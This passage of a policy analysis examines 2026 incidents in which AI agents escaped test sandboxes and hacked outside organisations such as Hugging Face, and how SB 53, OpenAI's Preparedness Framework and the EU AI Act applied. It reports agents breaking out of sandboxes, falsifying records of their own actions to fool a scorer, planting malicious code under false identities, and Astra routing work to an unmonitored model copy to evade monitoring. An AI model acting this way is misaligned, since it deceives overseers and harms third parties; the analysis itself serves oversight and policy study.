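### The category on deception

The remaining category requires no harm, but an event must meet all five of its conditions. In July, Arnold and Llerena found it unclear whether the intrusion met them. They wrote before the outside investigators published their findings on concealment.

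The rule requires that the model used deceptive techniques. In July it was doubtful that the agents had, because they might have tried everything that could solve the task without hiding any of it. The August findings make the condition much easier to meet. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had learned to falsify the records of their own actions, so that a transcript showed one action when the agent had taken another. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained such false entries. All the examples the investigators found were small tests of the technique, but falsifying a record is deception by any ordinary definition.

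The deception must also be against the developer. In every case the investigators saw, agents that wrote about falsifying records wanted to trick the automated scorer, "not humans". OpenAI could argue, weakly, that fooling software isn't the same as fooling the company, but it ran the test and would have received the false result. An employee who falsifies a timesheet deceives the employer even if only a computer reads it. The check the agents wanted to defeat didn't exist, but that probably doesn't matter, because the law refers to using deceptive techniques and doesn't require them to succeed. One agent also gave a harmless-sounding description to a malicious change it proposed to Hugging Face's code, but that doesn't count because it deceived Hugging Face, not OpenAI.

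Whether the agents used deception to get around OpenAI's controls or monitoring is a harder question, and a court could reasonably decide it either way. The sandbox was plainly a control, but the agents escaped it by exploiting software flaws, which isn't necessarily deceptive. They also falsified records to get a better score, though a scorer normally measures performance. However, the instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw, and they believed the scorer would enforce this rule by reading their transcripts, so they were arguably trying to defeat a form of monitoring. OpenAI would rely on those transcripts too to find out what its agents had done.

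The sharpest public disagreement is over the law's exception for tests, which probably doesn't apply here. The law excludes deception only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and ExploitGym tests hacking against a practice target. Arnold and Llerena point out that nothing suggests OpenAI designed it to produce an attack on a real company, and the same reasoning applies to falsified records. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading would let a developer avoid reporting almost anything that happened during a test, which would make the words "designed to elicit this behavior" pointless.

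Finally, the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this condition was the hardest to satisfy, because stealing test data is far less serious than causing mass injury. The best evidence that the condition was met is OpenAI's August account, in which the company wrote that highly capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes both evading a developer's control and carrying out unsupervised cyberattacks.

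But the law ties the increased risk to the deception, and the most alarming part of this incident was the break-in. A few false log entries, made as experiments, are much weaker evidence of that risk. The counterargument is that an agent that can falsify its records could hide a worse attack next time.

Invented probabilities can illustrate how much the August facts matter. Suppose that in both July and August, an authority had an 85% chance of proving the condition on the developer, 60% for the one on its controls and 90% for the one on the exception for tests. In July, it might also have had a 50% chance of proving deceptive techniques and a 30% chance of proving increased catastrophic risk. If the conditions are independent, its chance of proving all five was about 7%. If the August reports raised the last two chances to 95% and 50%, the total would be about 22%, roughly triple the July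 figure, but OpenAI's lawyers could still advise with some confidence that no report was due.

### What the outside investigators could examine

The evidence on concealment comes from an investigation whose scope OpenAI defined. The investigators could examine events from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, beginning on 7 July, probably because nearly all the transcripts date from then or later.

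These dates leave out the first messages and internet access in May, and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own network between 13 and 19 July. The July period might be the most important for SB 53, because the law's deception category concerns a model that subverts its developer's controls. Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent erasing its past actions from a transcript, but they could not rule out that agents did so after gaining wider access to OpenAI's systems.

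The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned fixes. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that this left open what OpenAI knew and when. Those questions matter for a reporting rule because the deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident.

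The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not question the research model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away. They had far too many transcripts to read, so they analysed them with copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and that its summaries may have made the agents' deception look more innocent than it was. It once failed to make clear that the proposed change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. The finding that the agents were trying to fool only the scorer could therefore be too generous to them.

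OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators said that, apart from the removals the report points out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, although they used about $400,000 in free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

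OpenAI deserves credit for cooperating as far as it did. No law required it to let the investigators in, but it twice invited them back and gave them a much fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. Without their work, the public would know much less about the falsified records. But investigators who depend on a company's invitation have to accept the limits it sets.

### The state's answer

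On 10 August, two committees of the California Assembly held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity (transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the privacy committee's chair, asked whether the state's reporting portal had received any reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services (OES), replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic to share information, but OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53. He didn't say how many reports the portal had received.

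Snow gave no reasons either, and presented the point as one Bauer-Kahan had already mentioned. Earlier in the hearing, Bauer-Kahan had said loss of control required 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Those thresholds are for the catastrophe category, whereas loss of control requires only one injury. The mistake makes no difference in this case, but neither of them mentioned deception, the only category in doubt. It isn't clear from the exchange whether the OES had considered it.

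The office also answered before all the facts were known. An OpenAI representative told the same hearing that the company couldn't yet give a legal classification because it was still investigating. The findings on falsified records appeared 16 days later.

Bauer-Kahan doubted that the law was working. The assemblymember said that no company had met its thresholds when it passed, and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Mission Local took "thresholds" to mean the level of danger that requires a report. Bauer-Kahan may instead have meant how large a developer must be for the law to cover it, since a later question listed what seem to be the law's computing and financial thresholds alongside the harms. In that case, Bauer-Kahan was questioning whether the law covered any developer. Bauer-Kahan gave no example of a company breaking the law, but outsiders would have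 trouble finding one because incident reports are confidential.

Snow acknowledged that the state had learned of the summer's incidents through voluntary disclosure. The OES had since briefed frontier developers on their duties under SB 53. More than seven months after the law took effect, the office was still writing its procedures for responding to a serious report. If OpenAI had filed a report in July, the office might not have had a settled plan for handling it.

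A spokesperson for the OES later defended the law, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a sensible general principle, since the state's AI law has no reason to require a report if criminals trick an OpenAI accountant into revealing a password. But the AI models carried out the Hugging Face attack themselves, and few critics were asking for a rule that covers every incident.

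The OES does not appear to have publicly revisited its answer after the August reports. Mission Local published the spokesperson's defence on 9 September, two weeks after the new evidence came out, but the defence doesn't address the falsified records. By then, Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced an investigation into the hack. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California published recommendations for new AI safety legislation in November.

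### Mostly a coverage gap

Nobody was hurt, so the incident fell outside the three categories that require harm without OpenAI having to reclassify it. An impartial reader would have reached the same conclusion as the company's lawyers. OpenAI also publicly called the incident unprecedented, which a company trying to keep it below a threshold would be unlikely to do.

It is less clear whether the incident fell under the deception category. On the facts available in July, an impartial reader would probably have concluded that the law required no report. By the end of August, the same reader might have hesitated, mainly over whether the deception itself showed a greater catastrophic risk. That isn't evidence that OpenAI reclassified the incident, but the OES gave a firm answer to an open question and has not explained its reasoning. The best description is a gap in the law's coverage, with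 one category unresolved.

Legislators created much of the gap when they narrowed SB 53 in 2025. The July version covered deception of this kind without requiring proof of increased catastrophic risk, and it covered loss of control that caused only property loss. Under that version, OpenAI would probably have had to file a report once it knew about the falsified records, and perhaps sooner because of Hugging Face's costs.

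State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would also have covered the incident. That is plausible, since the bill listed a model acting without a user's request as one kind of incident. But such an event counted only if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection as under SB 53. SB 1047 might have made more difference to the timing of a report, because its 72-hour deadline would have started once OpenAI knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. If the unauthorised internet access in late May had qualified, California could have received a report about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

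OpenAI also appears to regard the law as too narrow. On 21 August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The second change matters more here, because SB 53 already applies to unreleased frontier models and requires each report to state whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The law doesn't cover a break-in that injures nobody, whether or not the developer has released the model.

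Even if SB 53 had applied, the public would have learned little from it, because a report to the OES would have stayed confidential. OpenAI's public post of 21 July also gave more detail than the short statement the law requires. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more useful than anything the state would receive under the law.

Arnold and Llerena list questions that a useful report would answer, such as how secure the sandbox was, how long the developer took to notice the breach and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. SB 53 doesn't require developers to answer any of them. OpenAI's August account addressed several, including whether there had been earlier warning signs, but another company might have left this information out.

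### Disclosures by other developers

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search about 141,000 logs from its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations, as The Indian Express reported. European Commission officials said the next day that both companies had briefed them before going public.

Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the California hearing that Claude had not escaped from a sandbox. An outside company that ran the tests had left an internet connection open by mistake, although Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access. The organisations Claude broke into had names similar to those of the practice targets. Guru said both that the models believed they were still in the exercise and that Claude realised it could reach the internet. Both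 statements can be true if Claude thought the real systems were part of the test.

SB 53 fits these cases even less well than the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody has reported an injury, and a model that attacks the wrong target by mistake hasn't deceived its developer. Guru added that one of the models was not a frontier model. If so, SB 53 wouldn't require Anthropic to report that model's actions even if someone had been hurt. She asked whether the law's computing threshold was too high.

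In late July KQED named Meta among the developers that had disclosed no similar incidents, and warned that their silence did not mean that nothing had happened. Meta confirmed this within about three weeks by disclosing a similar incident, which Snow included in the list of recent cases on 10 August. By late August the UK government's AI Security Institute had also published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cybersecurity tests. Wijk and colleagues cite it as evidence that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too.

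Nobody can work out from these disclosures how many incidents have occurred, because developers may not notice every incident or reveal every one they notice. Five disclosures could mean 20 incidents if developers notice half of all incidents and reveal half of those, or 250 if they notice a fifth and reveal a tenth of those.

Developers also notice a larger share of incidents when they look harder. Anthropic's three cases were in its logs before OpenAI's announcement gave it a reason to search for them. A developer that keeps poor logs, or never searches them, will have nothing to disclose and may look safer than Anthropic. The American data on car crashes had the same weakness.

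Some incidents came to light only later. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a May incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. According to Mission Local, Reuters connected OpenAI in early September to another May incident, in which agents hijacked a German website. The first round of disclosures was therefore incomplete, though these cases don't show how much is still missing.

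A second, independent list of incidents would help, as it did for American workplace injuries. If victims had separately discovered ten intrusions by AI agents and developers had disclosed four of them, developers would seem to be disclosing about 40% of incidents. But victims often can't tell whose model attacked them, as Hugging Face couldn't on 16 July, and the two lists wouldn't be independent because one company's announcement can prompt another's.

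METR has documented 44 cases in which leading companies' agents escaped from tests, falsified results or did things their users hadn't wanted, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Many of these may be far less serious than a break-in at another company. The figure is a minimum, since METR can count only the incidents it learns about.

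## August–September 2026: OpenAI's Astra reaches the Critical threshold

Seventeen days after OpenAI named its own models as the attackers of Hugging Face, it announced that Astra, a model that had taken no part in the attack, might have reached the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had worked out strong enough safeguards, so Astra became the fullest public test so far of an if-then commitment. The company paused some of the work, continued the rest and released the model within four weeks.

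### What OpenAI had promised

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. Security researchers call these attacks zero-day exploits, because the software's maker has had no time to fix the flaw. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said this threshold "sounds extremely high".

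At this threshold, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Taken literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has written down an adequate standard, even if nobody has built the safeguards yet. A separate rule does require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, but the framework gives examples of suitable safeguards only for High, the level below Critical. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it had not done so by August 2026.

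If OpenAI only forecasts that a model will become Critical, the framework requires extra safeguards during development but not a halt. It doesn't specify which rule applies when OpenAI can't tell whether a model has already crossed the threshold, which was the situation on 7 August.

### Two reasons to slow down

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. By then it was already slowing down because of the Hugging Face intrusion.

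| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the intrusion | Paused frontier models in its research clusters if they could run code or use tools that reach the internet | The intrusion |
| For two weeks after the intrusion | Paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards for completing tasks, for the latest models it meant to release | The intrusion |
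| 7 August | Paused Astra work that didn't meet new security controls | The threshold |
| 18 August | Published an account of the slowdown; the largest planned training run was still on hold | Both |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | The threshold |
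| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra | |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, places the two-week pause after the intrusion and says it was meant to strengthen the systems used for training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* supports this order of events. Earlier in the week of the 7 August announcement, an OpenAI engineer had told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI's account of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), is less clear. It mentions both the intrusion and the threshold before describing the pause, so a reader could easily credit the pause to the framework.

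Reaching the threshold led to a narrower set of measures. OpenAI encrypted Astra's weights, put Astra under its strictest security rules and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. It also began to require alignment tests before staff could use an Astra model internally. The cause of the delay to the large training run is less clear. The run was for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI wanted both a safer training environment and better evidence that its models were aligned. If Astra had reached the threshold in a summer with fewer incidents, the framework alone might have interrupted much less work.

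### A halt that applied to part of the work

Astra work that met the new controls never had to stop. On 18 August "a significant number" of tasks were still waiting, and OpenAI was moving safety research to the new systems first. Smaller training runs continued while the large one was delayed.

This is less than the framework's wording suggests, since "halt further development" most naturally means all development of the model. OpenAI has two defences. By 7 August it had found only that Astra might be Critical. It also announced its new controls that day, so it could argue that it had specified the necessary safeguards and could allow any work that met them.

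The first defence fits badly with OpenAI's earlier practice. When it couldn't rule out that ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex were High, it treated them as High. The same caution with Astra would have meant a full halt until a Critical standard existed. The second defence is better, but nobody outside the company could check it, because OpenAI had published a list of measures but no standard to compare them with.

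OpenAI also restarted the large run four days before it formally designated Astra Critical, so the duty to halt never applied to a model it had officially placed at that level. There is no sign that the company delayed the designation for this reason, and it had good grounds to spend those weeks testing. But the framework sets no deadline for moving from "cannot rule out" to a formal finding. Another company with the same rule could avoid halting by waiting until its safeguards were ready before announcing the finding.

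### The evidence for the designation

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI made a newer version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while generating much less text, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. It also solved 42.4% of ExploitGym, the set of tasks behind the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

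Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a chain of exploits that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user's account.

These results are impressive, but a company that wanted to stay below the threshold could have argued that they didn't meet it. The definition requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened systems, and the examples OpenAI published come from a few. OpenAI applied the Critical designation despite this doubt, which is the opposite of reclassification. By 1 September, however, the safeguards were ready and the designation no longer delayed anything.

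Astra was the first model OpenAI designated as Critical, so the company had not given that designation to the research model that led the July attack. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the agents got into Hugging Face with exposed login details, which takes less skill than finding new flaws in a hardened system. Even so, a model could break into another company unprompted without triggering the rule for models with the most dangerous hacking abilities.

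### Who judged the safeguards

OpenAI decided for itself that Astra was safe enough to release. Under its framework, the company's leadership makes that decision with advice from the Safety Advisory Group, and the board can reverse it. In its posts, OpenAI says only that "we believe" the safeguards are sufficient, and does not describe the group's advice.

The people who would normally do this work were in some turmoil. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company disputed this, saying the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had also recently left (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). None of this proves that the judgement was poor, but the lack of detail about who made it is more awkward as a result.

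The safeguards had to work against both malicious users and the model itself. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that refusal rate, someone who made ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI therefore also relies on other safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous exchanges and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts. At launch, it blocked ordinary users from creating exploits and gave advanced access only to a small group of testers.

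To check Astra's own behaviour, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added a tempting target that the agent had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the target in more than half of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI later updated its safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to warn that a clean result in one kind of test doesn't show that Astra will respect every limit.

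### What outside testers saw

The UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, examined Astra before its release. The institute simulated difficult hacking exercises in which the internet seemed to be available by accident. Astra sometimes attacked software projects outside the exercise. For example, it invented identities and made useful contributions first so that developers would trust its malicious code. It attacked outside projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it.

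That result is worse than the one from OpenAI's planted-target test, on a question close to the one the July attack raised. It is hard to interpret because Astra often suspected that the exercise was a simulation, and might behave better if it believed the targets were real. But in some earlier incidents, models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they attacked it. OpenAI's 1 September post reported the planted-target result but not the institute's, which appeared in the system card on the day of release.

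Apollo had three days to test Astra, and could read its reasoning at high volume for only two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. At the two highest reasoning settings, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% and 51% of samples, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence either way.

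OpenAI kept its promise of 7 August to involve outside testers, but these two had little time, and the institute couldn't finish its planned tests of whether Astra can evade monitoring while working as an agent. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements giving longer access to Apollo and three other evaluators, and Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman pledged in September.

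### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's 18 August account also describes a new internal rule that is more like a tripwire than the Critical threshold is. It works in the following order.

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the short piece of text that a model produces at each step.
2. If a detector finds something suspicious, it passes the case to more powerful automated investigators. They examine the model's reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.
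3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system picking up the activity.
4. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. Those teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last step puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, so an unclear case should end in a pause. In July, OpenAI connected the agents to the attack only about a week after Hugging Face had cut them off. Under the new rule, if everyone meets the targets, such activity should stop within about an hour of the monitors first detecting it.

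The rule still relies on staff, whom OpenAI "expected" to pause, and OpenAI doesn't explain in its account what they must show before work can resume. A team close to a deadline might also convince itself that an alert is false, although the word "conclusively" makes that harder to defend afterwards.

A more basic weakness is that only a top-priority alert triggers a response. When OpenAI's researchers told Astra to sabotage simulated company services and hide the sabotage, the model sometimes avoided setting off such an alert. In one run, it sent work to an unmonitored copy of a model and described the change as a permitted test. A more sensitive monitor that could see everything caught nearly all such attempts. But Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, and OpenAI acknowledges its monitoring may become less reliable if this trend continues.

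Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers (the computing models use when they run). The increase in OpenAI's total computing is proportionally smaller, because the 20% doesn't apply to the calculations that update a model during training. It is still a considerable expense, and the rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

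On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training exploited a configuration error to get round the network barriers and gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The barriers that OpenAI had strengthened in August had failed within weeks, but OpenAI responded far more quickly and broadly than in May, when it noticed similar activity and carried on.

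By November OpenAI had removed some human discretion. Work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A separate control can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

### Was the pause late or partial?

The slowdown drew two main criticisms. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* asked whether it had come too late, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in the previous three weeks. Axios pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

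Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution". Altman said the company had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, responded to the worry that the pause would be brief by saying teams would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

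The criticism that OpenAI acted late is fair for the intrusion, because an OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in May. It is weaker for the threshold, because OpenAI restricted work on Astra within a day of concluding that the model might be Critical, and almost four weeks before releasing it. The pause was only partial, as critics said, though a full stop would also have delayed the safety tests that OpenAI needed to run on Astra.

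Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the pause as a good sign and argued that what matters is whether developers give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the effort was legitimate but expected the pause's length to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment. He also thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. If so, pressure from the company's own staff helped enforce a pause that no regulator could have enforced.

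Anthropic took the opposite position that month, saying its existing safeguards made a pause unnecessary. In February it had dropped its own commitment to pause, so no rule required it to pause.

### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It does not appear to have published a new version since. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", and as of early November, the newest entries in its list of safety announcements did not include such a framework.

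The 2025 text concentrates on what a model can do and on the safeguards it needs before release. OpenAI has announced that it now wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The new version is therefore likely to add a check on every large run, whether or not the model has crossed a capability threshold. It isn't yet clear whether the new version will keep the duty to halt.

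In the meantime the 2025 text still applies, but its most demanding clause, the halt on development, may already constrain OpenAI much less in cybersecurity. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and the company can now cite the ones it used for Astra. It could therefore develop the next model with Critical hacking skills without stopping, if it judged that those safeguards were still good enough.

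## August–December 2026: what authorities did about the incidents

OpenAI itself decided when to pause and resume work on Astra. Public authorities took longer to act on the summer's incidents. The European Commission had sent its first formal questions to developers by 9 October, and California sued OpenAI on 16 November, almost four months after the company said its models had attacked Hugging Face. These authorities mostly used powers that don't depend on an incident report.

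### The Commission gains its powers

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their hacking incidents in July, before they told the public. The EU's duty to report serious incidents had applied to them for almost a year, but the Commission couldn't yet enforce it. Until 2 August, the AI Office could only engage with developers informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* This could be slow. The Next Web reported that Anthropic agreed to give the EU access to its Mythos model only in June, after months of requests. In The Indian Express's report on the July briefings, a Commission official said only that the Commission would see whether to follow up "more formally".

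Two days later it could, because its powers to demand information (Article 91 of the AI Act), evaluate models (Article 92) and require corrective measures (Article 93) took effect. A developer can't safely ignore the questions even if it believes it owed no incident report. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request or giving misleading answers is "finable on its own".

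The AI Office also gained 38 staff and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The experts behind the safety chapter of the Code of Practice had asked for such a channel a year earlier. The channel could be very important for incidents inside a developer's own systems, because employees may be the only witnesses.

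### OpenAI's report on the German wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and filled it with messages. The public learned of this only in early September. On 7 September, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. He said the Commission was examining it and that this was not the first recent loss of control, according to Interfax-Ukraine. The news agency attributes OpenAI's duties to the EU's Digital Services Act, but that is probably a mistake, because the Commission's new powers in early August came from the AI Act.

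OpenAI probably did not have to file the report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, compares the episode with the four kinds of harm in Article 3(49). Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account describes a breach of fundamental-rights law. That leaves serious harm to property. The wiki's owner may have had to clean it up or restore old pages, but that is hard to call serious harm unless the agents destroyed something valuable.

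There is a stronger argument that a report was due under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and on the broader reading, a breach counts even if it causes none of the four harms. Whether this episode was a serious breach depends on how the agents took control. It might qualify if they stole an administrator's password, but if the wiki let anybody edit its pages, they may have done little more than post a lot of unwanted text.

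Hennis suggests two reasons why OpenAI might have filed anyway. Under the Code, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI had also just said publicly that it needed to disclose more, so reading the law narrowly would have looked bad. Both reasons are plausible, and the second fits the earlier model of when a company gains by filing, because a report does less harm to a company that has little left to hide.

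The Code also lists monitoring public forums as one way a developer may find out what its models are doing after release. Such monitoring might have found the wiki in the spring, but the Code doesn't require this method, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI was using it.

Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said when the report arrived or which provision it was filed under, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was on time. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks before the company said anything publicly. If, hypothetically, they learned of it on 10 August and filed the report on 4 September, the report would have been 20 days late for a serious cybersecurity breach, or ten days late for another serious incident under the Code. If the episode was neither, OpenAI had no deadline. The Act's confidentiality rules may explain part of the Commission's silence, though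 it could probably name the legal basis without revealing confidential information.

### Formal questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient, and sent both companies formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this on 14 October. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the same day that the Office had sent requests, but didn't name the recipients.

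The requests cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Under security, the Office asked whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. That is the right question to ask about the Hugging Face intrusion, but OpenAI had excluded part of it, the effectiveness of its safeguards, from the independent investigation in August.

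On 9 October Virkkunen told the Act's panel of scientific advisers that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. This makes it harder to judge what the incidents caused, because the Office might have sent a general round of questions in its first months of enforcement anyway. The summer's break-ins probably still influenced what it asked and how soon.

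On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Before fining either company, the Commission would have to send it preliminary findings and let it respond, so a penalty is unlikely to come quickly.

### Whether the AI Act covers models under test

The companies may be able to argue that the Act didn't apply to the incidents. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing.

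Two provisions of the EU AI Act support the argument that Article 55 doesn't require companies to report incidents involving unreleased research models. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release from its definition of a general-purpose AI model. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI had never released. If that model wasn't yet a general-purpose AI model under the Act, Article 55 imposed no duty to report what it did. The exemption has a sensible purpose, since regulators can't supervise every laboratory experiment.

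Article 2(6) separately exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. This exemption fits these cases less well, because OpenAI and Anthropic test models largely to prepare commercial products.

One counterargument is that Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face is a real company. Article 3(57) weakens this argument because it defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI meant to run a simulation, but its agents left it.

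Article 55(1)(b) is more helpful to the Commission. It requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, release or use. Mentioning development would be odd if the Act ignored everything before release. A developer could reply that the duty begins at release and then covers risks that arose earlier. But Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the computing threshold, which can happen while the model is still in training. This suggests that supervision was meant to begin before release.

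The Commission's best argument may be that the remaining 5% of the attackers in July, about 35 agents, were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. An exemption for testing before release doesn't obviously cover tests of a model that people can already buy. OpenAI could answer that it had switched off Sol's usual filters, so it wasn't testing the version it sold. But the filters are separate from the model, and developers could avoid the Act too easily if switching them off turned a released model into a research project.

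The Commission therefore seems to have a good case on the copies of Sol and a more doubtful one on the research model. The Code covers development before release, but a voluntary code can't extend the scope of the Act. If the EU's courts accept the exemption, the Act will have a large gap, because developers usually test their most capable models before they release them.

### California sues under general law

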